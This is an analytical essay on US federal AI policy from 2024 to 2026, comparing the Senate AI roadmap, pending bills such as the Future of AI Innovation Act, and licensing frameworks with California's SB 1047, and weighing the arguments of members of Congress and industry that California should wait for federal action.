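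Congress was unlikely to pass more AI legislation in the autumn of 2026, although bills on frontier models were pending. In late September, News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026) reported that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the November elections was a "relatively toothless" one on electricity costs. The House had just passed a bill in response to public anger about data centres. The bill would direct states to consider adopting federal standards, according to Roll Call's *Bill aimed at voter anger over data centers passes House* (2026), but states could still reject them.

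### What the bill counts can show

People who say Congress has failed on AI often compare the number of bills it has introduced with the number it has passed. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*, MultiState, a firm that tracks bills for clients, counted 107 AI bills before Congress in 2024, the second year of the 118th Congress. State legislatures introduced 635 that year and enacted 99. In 2025 they introduced 1,208 and enacted 145.

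The Congressional Research Service found that members of Congress had introduced hundreds of bills mentioning AI since January 2017, but that fewer than 30 had become law by May 2025. Nearly half of those were provisions in spending or defence bills. House and Senate leaders tried to add a package of AI measures to a must-pass bill at the end of the 118th Congress, but Axios' *What's inside the FY25 NDAA for tech* (2024) reported that they did not reach a deal.

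The 119th Congress had enacted the TAKE IT DOWN Act and the AI sections of the 2025 defence act. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) listed many more proposals still active in August 2026, under headings such as consumer protection and restrictions on AI developers. The states legislated faster. Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, counted 159 state AI laws in 2025 and 109 more by 1 July 2026, slightly fewer than the 121 passed by the same point in 2025.

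These totals depend heavily on what one counts. *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA*, from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, lists 147 federal AI enactments between January 2020 and March 2025. That is several times the Congressional Research Service's total for a longer period, mainly because it counts each AI-focused part of a large law separately. The annual defence acts account for 111 of the 147, and the other 36 come from 19 other laws, so the total is about two dozen if one counts whole statutes. That is close to Stanford HAI's count of 25 federal AI laws from 2016 to 2025, which treats each large bill as one law.

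The number of laws also doesn't show how much they require. The Emerging Technology Observatory found that very few of the 147 enactments placed concrete requirements on AI systems. Most commissioned studies, supported research, brought experts together or called for further policies. One, for example, directed the Defense Department to design a pilot project on using AI to manage aerial refuelling. The count is evidence that Congress was busy, but it doesn't rebut Wiener's complaint about the lack of rules that bind companies.

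The low success rate of federal bills is weak evidence for the other side too. Most bills fail in every American legislature. MultiState puts the average success rate in the states below 15 percent and reports that 12 percent of the state AI bills of 2025 became law that year. Members often introduce bills to draw attention to an issue or to have a text ready for a later package, and several may introduce nearly the same proposal. Congress does pass a smaller share than the states, but the hundreds of failed bills mostly reflect how easy it is to introduce one.

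Comparing Congress with all the states together is also misleading, because it sets one legislature against fifty. Stanford HAI counted 150 state AI laws in 2025, an average of three per state. Over the decade from 2016, the average state enacted about eight, while Congress enacted 25. Only California, with 62, and Maryland, with 28, passed more, and Virginia passed the same number. The methods differ somewhat, since the state figures include only laws whose text contains the words "artificial intelligence", but by this measure Congress was one of the most active legislatures in the country. Stanford HAI also ranked it first among the national legislatures of the G20, a group of major economies. It warned, however, that one important law can matter more than dozens of narrow ones.

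Counting bills also doesn't show whether Congress failed to act or chose not to. Some members thought that existing laws were enough or that new rules would slow American companies down, so they saw the absence of a general AI statute as a success. Meanwhile, federal agencies were using powers that Congress had already given them, and Stanford HAI recorded 58 AI-related federal regulations in 2025, up from one in 2016. The lack of a federal statute on frontier models was a failure only if the risk called for one.

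## What did the 2024 Senate AI roadmap and the pending federal bills amount to?

While California debated SB 1047 in the summer of 2024, Congress had an AI policy document from four senators, two Senate bills that had just cleared committee, a House bill that had not advanced, and two outlines for licensing the most powerful models. None of the three bills would have required developers of frontier models to test them for catastrophic risks. Both outlines would have required such testing, but neither had yet become a bill.

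### From the Insight Forums to the roadmap

Chuck Schumer, the Democratic Senate majority leader, formed a working group on AI in 2023 with another Democrat, Martin Heinrich, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds and Todd Young. AI falls under many committees and Congress had little experience of it, so the four began by educating their colleagues. That summer they held three briefings, including the first classified briefing for all senators that dealt only with AI. In the autumn they hosted nine closed-door "Insight Forums", which drew more than 150 experts in total and covered subjects such as elections, copyright, national security and guarding against AI risks. The first forum included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, union leaders and civil rights advocates.

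The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group published *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), better known as the Senate AI roadmap, on 15 May 2024. Richards (2024), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, counted more than 80 recommendations in the 31-page document. Nearly all of them encourage a Senate committee to consider, explore or develop something, and none had legal force.

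The senators' firmest recommendation was to raise federal spending on non-defence AI innovation to at least $32 billion a year as soon as possible. They took this target from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an expert body that had reported to Congress in 2021. They also asked for emergency funding to close the gap between current spending and the target. In *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Release Of The Roadmap*, Schumer described this as a "$32 billion surge in emergency funding", but the $32 billion was a yearly total that included existing spending, so the emergency funding would have been less.

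The senators were much more specific about research than about dangerous models. On research, they named particular agencies, programmes and bills. For example, they urged Congress to pass the CREATE AI Act, which would have established in law a shared pool of computing power and data for researchers.

### What it said about frontier models and the states

The senators encouraged companies to test their systems in detail and not to release any that failed to meet industry standards. They did not say which standards they meant or what should happen to a company that ignored them.

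To decide which systems to regulate, some experts at the forums had proposed using technical measures such as computing power, and others had proposed looking at how people used a system. The senators preferred to look at a system's capabilities. They asked committees to support the development of standard tests and to look for proxies to use until tests could measure a capability directly. SB 1047's computing threshold was such a proxy.

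The roadmap came closest to SB 1047 when it asked committees to work out what circumstances would justify requiring a model to be evaluated before release. To impose that duty on developers, a committee would still have had to settle those circumstances, write them into a bill and get it through both chambers. SB 1047 had already defined them with thresholds for computing power and cost.

The four senators took extreme risks seriously. They acknowledged that AI could increase the danger from biological weapons, and they asked committees to assess the likelihood and risks of artificial general intelligence (loosely, AI that matches people at most intellectual work). They also wanted a way to decide when a system would be so dangerous in an adversary's hands that the government should classify it, as it does with nuclear weapons data. But the roadmap proposed no binding duty on frontier model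 developers.

The roadmap didn't propose to override state AI laws either. Its few references to the states concerned matters such as investment in research computing and the use of federal election-security tools. The senators supported a strong general privacy law but did not say whether it should override state privacy laws. They never asked states to wait for Congress, so opponents of SB 1047 who cited the roadmap had to make that argument themselves.

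### Praise and criticism

Business groups mostly welcomed the roadmap. Richards was pleased that many of its recommendations matched the Chamber's own, and IBM's chief executive promised to help implement it. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *BPC Applauds the Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Policy in the U.S. Senate* praised it for balancing AI's benefits against its dangers. In Ripon Advance's *Young, Rounds release AI policy roadmap*, Young called the roadmap the most comprehensive set of bipartisan AI recommendations the legislative branch had ever issued.

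Civil society groups were much less happy. Miller and Hendrix (2024), in *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation*, collected almost uniformly negative responses from more than a dozen experts. Alondra Nelson, who had led the Biden White House's work on a "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights", complained that a year of closed-door meetings had produced a document stripped of corporate accountability. Damon Hewitt of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law compared it to a treadmill. Several groups published a "shadow report" which, according to Axios (2024), argued that an industry-led process was bound to fail the public. The libertarian magazine Reason also dismissed the document as a "wish list" in *Senate's AI Roadmap Released*.

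Most of these critics were worried about discrimination, surveillance and corporate power. Spencer Overton, a law professor, found only three uses of the word "bias" in the document, two of them in the appendix. SB 1047 would not have addressed these concerns, because it dealt only with catastrophes, but some of the criticism also applies to frontier models. The privacy group EPIC, in *Senate AI Roadmap Fails to Recognize or Address AI Harms* (2024), called the document a roadmap for developing AI but not a meaningful one for regulating it. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, wrote that its proposals were "no substitute for enforceable law". They wanted companies to show that their products were safe before releasing them.

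Kak and West also called the forums a "stalling tactic". The timetable gives this claim some support, since the roadmap appeared with less than eight months of the 118th Congress left and an election still to come. But the forums did not stop anyone from writing bills, and senators introduced one of the most important, discussed below, while the forums were under way.

Schumer's defence was that Senate committees write the laws and that nothing passes without support from both parties. That is a fair account of how the Senate works, so the bills are a better test of Congress's progress than the roadmap. Schumer hoped to pass some AI legislation by the end of the year, starting with whatever was ready.

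### The bills before Congress

Maria Cantwell, the Democratic chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, introduced the Future of AI Innovation Act (S. 4178) with Young in April 2024. Schumer and Rounds also cosponsored it (U.S. Congress, 2024), so three of the roadmap's four senators backed the bill. Its main purpose was to establish the US AI Safety Institute in statute. The Biden administration had created the institute without legislation, so a later administration could reshape it without asking Congress.

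Cantwell and Young's committee text, the U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024), would have directed the institute to assess AI systems using information that was public or that companies chose to provide. It would also have set up a programme in which developers could volunteer their foundation models, large models that can be adapted to many tasks, for federal testing. Testers would have given priority to security risks such as autonomous cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, which overlap closely with the critical harms in SB 1047.

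But the bill gave the institute's director no new enforcement power. A developer could have refused to take part, or released its model after bad results, without breaking the law. The version Congress printed in December kept the test programme voluntary and would have ended it after seven years.

The Future of AI Innovation Act would therefore have worked better as a companion to SB 1047 than as a replacement. California's bill required developers to consider the institute's guidance, so a permanent institute with a testing programme would have made the state law easier to comply with. The House had a similar bill, the AI Advancement and Reliability Act. In *How Does FAIIA Compare to AIARA?*, Tsalidis and Klein (2024) noted that both bills aimed to write a body like the existing institute into law.

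The AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act (S. 3312) would have been binding. John Thune, then the second-ranking Republican in the Senate, introduced it in November 2023 with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2024* (2024) lists six more sponsors from both parties.

The duties in this bill depended on how people used an AI system. The amended text defined two groups of uses, and covered a system only if its use posed a significant risk to safety or violated people's rights. "High-impact" systems made decisions about access to services and opportunities such as housing, jobs, credit and health care. A company that deployed one would have had to send the Commerce Department a transparency report before deployment and every year afterwards. "Critical-impact" systems helped to run infrastructure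 such as the power grid, collected biometric data without consent, or guided decisions in criminal justice. Their deployers would have had to assess the risks at least 30 days before release and at least every two years afterwards. They would also have had to certify that they met federal testing standards, once the department had written them.

The bill would have given the Commerce Department a year to draw up a plan, and the department could not have issued any standard before finishing it. After that, a standard normally could not have taken effect for at least 180 days. If Congress had enacted the bill in December 2024 and the department had used the whole year, the first standard would have applied from about the middle of 2026.

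The bill could have covered an electricity company that used a frontier model to control part of the grid. It would not have covered a company that released a chatbot capable of helping someone make a pathogen, because helping to make pathogens was not a listed use. A developer that supplied the electricity company's model would mainly have had to give the company information about the model's training data, known capabilities and risks.

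The Commerce Department could have fined violators up to $300,000 or twice the value of the AI product, whichever was greater. It could have banned a system if the company intentionally broke the law, but it could not have blocked a release based on a risk assessment. SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing a model that still posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, had pointed out several of these weaknesses before the committee amended the bill. Its *FLI Recommendations for the AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023* (2024) called the bill the most comprehensive framework for high-risk AI yet introduced in Congress. But the institute wanted the bill to cover general-purpose systems more capable than OpenAI's GPT-4 and to require independent checks instead of letting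 companies certify themselves. It also calculated that a $300,000 fine was 0.00014 percent of Microsoft's annual revenue.

The committee fixed one fault the institute had identified. The original bill counted a risk as significant only if the harm was severe, highly probable and long-lasting, which would have excluded most catastrophes, since they are improbable. In the amended text, severity alone was enough. But the committee kept self-certification and still did not cover general-purpose models as such.

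Democrats Don Beyer of Virginia and Anna Eshoo, who would later oppose SB 1047, introduced the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act (H.R. 6881) on 22 December 2023 (U.S. Congress, 2023). It would have required the Federal Trade Commission to write rules within nine months on what companies must disclose about their foundation models, including training data, capabilities, limitations and benchmark performance, according to BillTrack50, a legislative tracking service. The commission could have enforced the rules, so the bill was binding, and it covered frontier models. But it required only disclosure, so a developer could have complied by honestly describing a dangerous model. The House committee that received the bill never acted on it.

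### The two licensing outlines

The federal proposals that most resembled SB 1047 were not yet bills. In September 2023 Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, who led the Senate subcommittee on privacy and technology, published a one-page framework for an AI law. It called for a new independent body to license companies that developed sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4. To get a licence, a company would need to manage risks, test its models before release and report incidents. The new body could enforce the rules, and people harmed by a model could sue. The senators did not introduce a comprehensive bill based on the framework during the 118th Congress.

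In April 2024 Republican senators Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran, Democrat Jack Reed and independent Angus King proposed a framework for extreme AI risks. They addressed it to the four senators of the working group a month before the roadmap came out. It covered only biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber threats from models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same figure as in SB 1047. Developers would have to tell a federal body about such a model, build in safeguards against these threats and obtain a licence before releasing it. The framework left open whether an existing department or a new agency should issue licences.

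Both outlines were stricter than SB 1047, which required no licence. The roadmap did not adopt licensing either. A company that found SB 1047 too burdensome would have had little reason to prefer either outline, except that a single federal licence might have spared it from dealing with several states.

| Proposal | Covers frontier models? | Requires safety testing? | Enforceable? | Overrides state law? |
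|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Yes, above 10^26 operations and $100 million | Yes, before release | Yes, by the state attorney general | Not applicable |
| Future of AI Innovation Act | Yes, if the developer volunteers | No | No | No |
| AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act | Only in certain high-risk uses | Only for critical-impact uses | Yes, by the Commerce Department | No express provision |
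| AI Foundation Model Transparency Act | Yes | No, only disclosure | Yes, by the Federal Trade Commission | No express provision |
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework | Yes | Yes, to get a licence | Yes, if enacted | Not proposed |
| Romney group's framework | Yes, above 10^26 operations | Yes, to get a licence | Yes, if enacted | Not proposed |

The last column matters for the complaint about a patchwork of state laws, because California could probably still have enacted SB 1047 even if Congress had passed all three bills. A court might have found that some state duty conflicted with a federal one, but the Thune–Klobuchar bill and SB 1047 mostly regulated different companies for different reasons. None of the three bills would have given companies one national rule for frontier models.

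### What was pending in August 2024

The Senate Commerce Committee had planned to consider some of its AI bills in May but pulled them from the agenda, the law firm DLA Piper wrote that August. The committee took them up on 31 July. It approved the Future of AI Innovation Act and the AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act by voice vote, which does not record how each member voted (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). The CREATE AI Act, which would mostly help researchers, needed a recorded vote and passed 19–7.

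Some people who worried about catastrophic risks were pleased. In *Four Bills Advance to Ensure Commonsense AI Governance and Innovation* (2024), the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, called the committee's package a pivotal step. The praise was reasonable if the bills were a beginning. Federal testers who had worked with frontier models for a few years would have been well placed to help Congress write a binding law, and the Thune–Klobuchar bill showed that a Republican leader could support enforceable rules on AI.

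But neither bill had reached the Senate floor, where a single objection can delay a bill for days. On 14 August, the law firm Mintz wrote in *Senate Commerce Committee Advances 10 AI Bills* (2024) that it thought they were unlikely to pass in that Congress, because the Senate would soon turn its attention to the election. It guessed that Schumer meant to attach some of them to a must-pass bill at the end of the year.

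When Wiener wrote to Lofgren on 11 August, none of the federal measures that might soon become law would have served SB 1047's main purpose, and the proposals that would have served it were not in any bill. Members of Congress could truthfully say that they were working on AI, but it was much harder to say that they were working on a replacement for SB 1047. The best candidate was the Romney group's framework, which had support from both parties and closely matched SB 1047 in scope, but it had no text that a committee could vote on.

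The case for waiting was stronger for anyone who thought voluntary testing was enough for the time being. The companies had already promised to test their models, and the Future of AI Innovation Act would have given them expert help from the government. On that view, Congress was close to doing what was needed. But people who held that view disagreed with Wiener about whether developers needed binding duties, and they would have had the same reason to oppose SB 1047 even if Congress had been doing nothing.

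### How the 118th Congress ended

The Commerce Committee formally sent both Senate bills to the full chamber on 18 December, more than four months after approving them and about two weeks before the Congress ended. Neither got a floor vote.

By then the attempt to attach a package of AI measures to the annual defence bill had failed. A government funding deal published on 17 December included one AI-related measure, the TAKE IT DOWN Act on intimate images, which the Commerce Committee had approved on the same day as the other bills. The deal collapsed after Musk and President-elect Trump attacked it, and Congress passed a shorter funding bill without the act.

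These failures are some evidence for Wiener's forecast, because a voluntary testing programme with sponsors in both parties, including the majority leader, should have been far easier to pass than SB 1047's duties. But large year-end bills fail or shrink for many reasons. The funding deal failed over spending and the debt limit, so its failure is little evidence of what Congress thought of AI.

The House had its own version of the roadmap. In February 2024, Speaker Mike Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, set up a task force of 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats, led by two Californians, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Ted Lieu. Its report, published on 17 December, had 66 findings and 89 recommendations. The members favoured gradual, sector-by-sector regulation through agencies that already knew their industries. They explained that Congress could preempt some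 state rules and leave others standing, and that preemption had benefits and drawbacks, but they did not settle what Congress should do about AI. Like the roadmap, the report was advice to other legislators and was not binding on developers.

On 19 December the Romney group introduced a bill, with Maggie Hassan, a Democrat, as an additional sponsor. LegiPlex, a legislative database, lists it as S. 5616. It would have established an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department to review frontier models for the dangers described in the April framework. The bill was much closer to SB 1047 than anything pending in August, but it came nearly three months after Newsom's veto and had no time to pass.

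All these bills expired with the 118th Congress on 3 January 2025, and two came back in 2026. Young and Cantwell revived theirs in February, again with voluntary standards (Axios, *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill*, 2026). The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs (2026) announced a new version of the transparency bill in March. In the meantime, the Trump administration had renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which it could do on its own authority because Congress had never written the institute into law.

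## Why did members of Congress and industry ask California to wait?

Most opponents of SB 1047 objected mainly to what the bill required. Some, including Lofgren, Eshoo and OpenAI, also asked California to leave frontier models to the federal government. They argued that Congress was already working on the issue, that the science was too immature to legislate on, that one national rule would be better than a patchwork of state laws, and that only the federal government could negotiate with other countries. The case for one national rule was the strongest, but it supported action by Congress more than it supported delay in California.

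### How the members' case changed

On 7 August 2024 Lofgren sent Wiener a letter, which the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) published. She wrote that the tests and standards behind the bill were badly underdeveloped, and that the bill focused on hypothetical catastrophes while neglecting present harms. She also feared that the bill would stop companies from releasing open models. Meta had just withheld an advanced model from Europe because of the rules there, and she thought companies might withhold models from California too. She mentioned her committee's jurisdiction over AI only to explain why she was writing to a state legislator, which she rarely did. She asked the legislature to set the bill aside for further study, but did not suggest that it should defer to Congress.

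Khanna didn't suggest that either in his own statement of 13 August, which Opportunity Now's *Silicon Valley Reps* reproduces. He agreed "wholeheartedly that there is a need for legislation" but thought SB 1047 would be ineffective and would punish small businesses. He wanted labels on AI-generated products, stronger privacy rules and serious antitrust law. None of these would have required developers to test models for catastrophic risks.

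Two days later Lofgren, Khanna and Eshoo joined five other California Democrats, Scott Peters, Tony Cárdenas, Ami Bera, Nanette Barragán and Lou Correa, in asking Newsom to veto the bill if it reached him. They conceded that it was "somewhat unusual" for members of Congress to comment on state legislation, Government Technology reported. The passages that journalists quoted mostly repeat Lofgren's objections. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill* (2024), for example, quotes the eight describing the methods for understanding and reducing AI risks as "still in their infancy". They also seem to have cited "ongoing work in Congress and in federal agencies" as an alternative to the bill, according to a later letter to them quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Vetoed California AI Bill Renews Pressure for Congress to Act* (2024).

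In a separate statement, Pelosi called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed". She mentioned the priority that "we in Congress and California" had given to AI, but according to The Voice of San Francisco she also pointed to the many other AI proposals in the California legislature. On 29 August she told KQED that California had "the responsibility to do the right thing", which is a request for a better California law rather than for California to stand aside. Politico had reported that Wiener might one day run for Pelosi's seat against her daughter, and Pelosi denied that her opposition was related to elections.

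Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) made the clearest request for deference in a letter on 19 August to Robert Rivas, the Speaker of the California Assembly. They acknowledged that they had fought to protect California laws from federal preemption before, naming the state's privacy laws and its special position under the Clean Air Act. But they wrote that sometimes the federal interest is substantial and states "should defer to the federal legislative efforts". They considered SB 1047 such a case because AI mattered to the national economy and to competition with China, and because only the federal government could secure other countries' cooperation.

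Lofgren and Eshoo had supported California's stricter air pollution rules under the Clean Air Act, a detailed federal scheme that left the state room to go further. Asking California to wait on frontier models was asking a lot, because no such scheme existed and the state would have been deferring to "efforts" rather than to a law. A substantial federal interest does not by itself distinguish the two cases, since air pollution crosses state borders and car manufacturing is a national industry.

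Lofgren held to this position after the veto, saying in the House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024) that the issue belonged at the federal level and that "Congress and the Administration are both moving on AI governance".

### Which federal work the critics cited

Opponents had been saying since February that the federal government was already dealing with the issue. ITIF's *California's Bill to Regulate Frontier AI Models Undercuts More Sensible Federal Efforts* (2024), an essay from the think tank's Center for Data Innovation, rejected Wiener's suggestion that federal action was unlikely. It cited Biden's executive order, the new AI Safety Institute and the consultations under way at the National Institute of Standards and Technology. All of these came from the executive branch, whereas Wiener's complaint was about Congress. The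 center still relied on the essay in August, when Omaar (2024) referred readers to it for the federal alternative in *Policy Highlight, Week of August 5, 2024*.

Trade groups made similar claims. In April CalChamber (2024), the California Chamber of Commerce, called AI safety an issue "appropriately being addressed at the federal level". U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) described the bill's requirements as premature and as a duplicate of federal efforts, but named none of those efforts. The two complaints are hard to reconcile, since requirements that duplicated existing federal ones could hardly be premature. The letter also did not mention the Senate AI roadmap, which the Chamber had praised in May. The Software & Information Industry Association and the Consumer Technology Association wrote in SIIA's *Request for Veto of SB 1047* (2024) that federally coordinated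 work should remain "the backbone" of AI safety. Their argument relied on voluntary cooperation between leading companies and the AI Safety Institute.

OpenAI (2024) gave the most detailed account of work in Congress. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told Wiener on 21 August that lawmakers had presented "a series of bills to regulate frontier AI models". His three examples were the Future of AI Innovation Act, the CREATE AI Act and the National Science Foundation AI Education Act. Kwon's description was wrong, because the first bill offered only voluntary tests and the other two dealt with research computing and with training workers.

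Only two of these critics cited the Senate AI roadmap, and neither used it to show that Congress was about to regulate frontier models. R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* called the bill "broadly inconsistent" with the direction that the Senate working group had suggested. In their Lawfare essay *Congress Should Preempt State AI Safety Legislation*, Ball and Rozenshtein (2024) pointed out that the senators had discussed existential risk at length but given model regulation a low priority, and that both main presidential candidates had declined to propose such regulation. They wrote that Congress's inaction might therefore be "a deliberate choice" rather than a result of gridlock.

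| Source | Asked for federal rules or coordination instead? | Federal work cited |
|---|---|---|
| ITIF, February | Yes | Executive order, AI Safety Institute, standards work |
| Ball and Rozenshtein, June | Yes, through preemption | Senate AI roadmap |
| R Street Institute coalition | No, asked for changes or withdrawal | Senate AI working group |
| Lofgren, 7 August | No, asked for further study | National AI Initiative Act, a federal report on open models |
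| Lofgren and Eshoo, 19 August | Yes | National AI Initiative Act, hearings, House task force, agency work |
| OpenAI, 21 August | Yes | Executive order, three pending bills |
| U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 22 August | Implied, by objecting to duplication | None named |
| SIIA, 30 August | Yes | AI Safety Institute |

In their letter to Rivas, Lofgren and Eshoo listed a lot of activity, including fifteen committee hearings since 2019 in which AI risks were a major focus. They did not name a pending bill, which is surprising because Eshoo had introduced one of the few relevant ones, the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act. But that bill had been stuck in committee for eight months, so mentioning it might have helped Wiener's case more than theirs.

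Wiener replied to OpenAI the same day in *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (Office of Senator Scott Wiener, 2024). He agreed that Congress would ideally handle the issue, but said it had not done so and he was sceptical it would. He argued that if California had followed OpenAI's reasoning earlier, it would never have passed its data privacy law, and Californians would have had "no protection whatsoever for their data". That exaggerates, because narrower federal privacy laws covered some data, but the general protections did come from the state.

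Two former OpenAI employees, Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024), wrote in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers on SB1047* that the listed federal bills would not protect whistleblowers or stop a company from releasing a product that would foreseeably cause a catastrophe. They also quoted OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, which feared that Congress would not act "in the necessary window of time". Anthropic had concluded that the amended SB 1047 was probably beneficial on balance. Because Anthropic would have had to obey SB 1047 and still shared Wiener's doubts about Congress, those doubts are harder to dismiss as a state politician's excuse.

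In *Setting the Record Straight*, Gandhi replied to the eight House members and Pelosi on behalf of Encode Justice, a youth group that co-sponsored the bill. He was surprised that legislators "mired in gridlock" on AI would try to obstruct a state. If they thought a state law was inappropriate, he wrote, they should draft a federal one aimed at the same risks, and Congress could then override California's. The challenge was fair, since they could introduce bills whenever they liked, but one member can't make Congress pass anything, and Lofgren and Eshoo were in the House minority.

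Ball and Rozenshtein's view conflicts with the claim that Congress was moving toward legislation. If Congress had deliberately decided not to regulate models, California had no federal law to wait for. Their inference from the roadmap was also rather bold, since the roadmap left committees to work out when testing should become compulsory, which is closer to postponing a decision than making one.

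### The state of the science

Lofgren's main objection was that nobody yet knew how to do what the bill required. Without standard tests, a developer could not reliably determine whether its model might cause a critical harm. She also wrote that the bill required firms to follow federal guidance that did not exist. In their later letter, she and Eshoo added that researchers disagreed even about the definitions and scope of AI safety.

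They supported this with research on "emergent abilities", skills that seem to appear suddenly as models grow. A statistical analysis had found that some of these jumps result from how researchers score tests. If a test gives credit only for a perfect answer, a model's score can stay near zero while the model steadily improves, then rise sharply. With partial credit, the same progress looks gradual. This is a good reason to distrust claims of sudden leaps, but it is little help in predicting whether models will become dangerous, since a skill that grows gradually can still reach a dangerous level. Gradual growth would even make SB 1047's testing duty easier to fulfil, because developers could see dangerous skills developing.

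Industry groups developed the same objection. The association that requested a veto in August argued that the bill assumed standards for measuring misuse and error that did not exist. In NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), other trade groups called the harms "entirely theoretical" because nobody had used a foundation model to cause mass casualties. They quoted the eight House members to support their case. OpenAI and the US Chamber of Commerce also cited Lofgren, so her letters gave the companies' case some congressional authority, although her first letter had not asked for deference.

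Gandhi answered that society need not wait for perfect information before reducing a risk. He wrote that SB 1047 required only reasonable care, and that the leading companies had already promised the White House they would run such tests. He also denied that the bill would force developers to follow federal guidance, and pointed out that the National Institute of Standards and Technology had published some in July. Part of this disagreement comes from changes to the bill. The February version required developers to implement such guidance, as the Center for Data Innovation had complained, but the final text required them only to consider it.

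A duty of reasonable care suits a young science better than a fixed test would, because what counts as reasonable changes as knowledge improves. But it also leaves developers unsure what a court will expect. Ball and Rozenshtein compared this to requiring the first car manufacturers to meet reasonable safety standards before anyone knew what those were, which they thought might have prevented any cars from being made. The comparison is inexact because the largest AI developers had published testing policies and commitments by 2024, though these were still new and varied by company.

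Even if the objection is right, it does not favour Congress over California, because a federal law passed in August 2024 would have relied on the same immature tests. The strongest argument for federal primacy here is that federal agencies had more experts and access to classified information, so they were better placed to improve the science. But they could have continued that work with SB 1047 in force.

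To reduce the risk of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, Lofgren and Eshoo instead proposed federal rules on the physical tools needed to make them. Such rules would have the advantage of hampering weapon-makers whichever AI model they used, including a foreign one. But they would not help against cyberattacks on infrastructure, which SB 1047 also covered, because those attacks require no laboratory or dangerous materials.

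### One rule for the whole country

OpenAI argued that a federal policy would "foster innovation" better than a patchwork of state laws and would help the United States lead in setting global standards. Kwon accepted that states had a role in matters such as deepfakes, bias in hiring, and building data centres and power plants. He wrote that frontier models should be treated like the telephone and the internet, which the federal government primarily regulates. However, state commissions set local telephone rates for most of the twentieth century, and by 2024 the states had passed most of the country's general internet privacy rules.

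Ball and Rozenshtein made a more careful case by distinguishing rules for models from rules for particular uses and rules for people's conduct. States could reasonably differ on whether employers should use AI to screen applicants, for example, because each state's rule would mostly affect hiring there. But a developer trains one model for customers everywhere, so a state rule that changes how the developer trains or tests that model affects the whole country.

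They considered fairness the most fundamental problem. Most of the leading AI companies were in California, so a California law could decide how much risk all Americans should accept, although most of them had no vote there. Wiener said he was protecting Californians, but this does not fully answer the objection, because he also hoped other states would follow. Without a law, however, a few company executives would make the same decision, and most Americans had no vote over them either. An epidemic that someone started in Ohio with a model's help would also endanger people in California.

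Gandhi, Saunders and Kokotajlo all offered the usual reassurance that Congress could preempt California later. Ball and Rozenshtein thought this was not enough, because companies decide on AI investments years in advance and a bad state law might do lasting damage before Congress removed it. But waiting could do lasting damage too if dangerous models arrived before a federal law did.

Ball and Rozenshtein wanted Congress to preempt state rules on AI models in advance, and suggested three ways to do it. Congress could forbid state laws that hindered the distribution of open models. It could reserve technical standards to federal agencies, except when states were buying AI for their own use. Or it could limit state liability rules by presuming that users are responsible for what they do with a model, unless someone shows otherwise. They did not ask for a federal safety law at the same time.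 They said they did not necessarily oppose one, but that preemption would give the country time to debate.

OpenAI's Kwon asked for federal rules in place of state rules, while Ball and Rozenshtein were prepared to have neither for some time. Someone who feared a patchwork of state laws might accept either position, but someone who feared a catastrophe would find Ball and Rozenshtein's much worse than SB 1047.

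Ball and Rozenshtein also observed that states do not have different electrical outlets, and said that such standards exist at the national level. Those standards come from the National Electrical Code, which a private association writes and states and cities adopt, often with their own changes. Congress did not impose them by preempting the states. States can sometimes avoid a patchwork by copying a common model. No patchwork of state safety laws for frontier models existed in 2024, because SB 1047 would have been the first. The fear was about what other states might do next, and the Center for Data Innovation warned that California often sets the tone for others.

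### National security and negotiations abroad

Kwon also argued that weapons of mass destruction are a national security matter. He wrote that federal defence, intelligence and technical agencies have the expertise to handle a crisis, and that states competing with them for scarce specialists would weaken everyone. The August amendments had partly addressed this concern by removing the planned Frontier Model Division. California would still have needed specialists to write guidance and bring cases, but far fewer than to run a laboratory for testing models.

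Wiener replied that making companies test their products for catastrophic risks could only strengthen national security. Some people with national security experience supported the bill, including John Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general who had led the Pentagon's AI centre, and Andrew Weber, a former assistant secretary of defense for nuclear, chemical and biological programmes. Shanahan said that the bill took up "where the White House Executive Order on AI left off".

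Lofgren and Eshoo added that AI crosses borders, so it would "fall to the federal government to negotiate" any international rules. They were right about the law, since the Constitution bars states from making treaties. Kwon listed several agreements the Biden administration had joined, including the declarations from the summits at Bletchley Park in 2023 and Seoul in 2024. These were political declarations and did not bind companies. A state that required the safety tests companies had promised at Seoul would have helped carry out such agreements.

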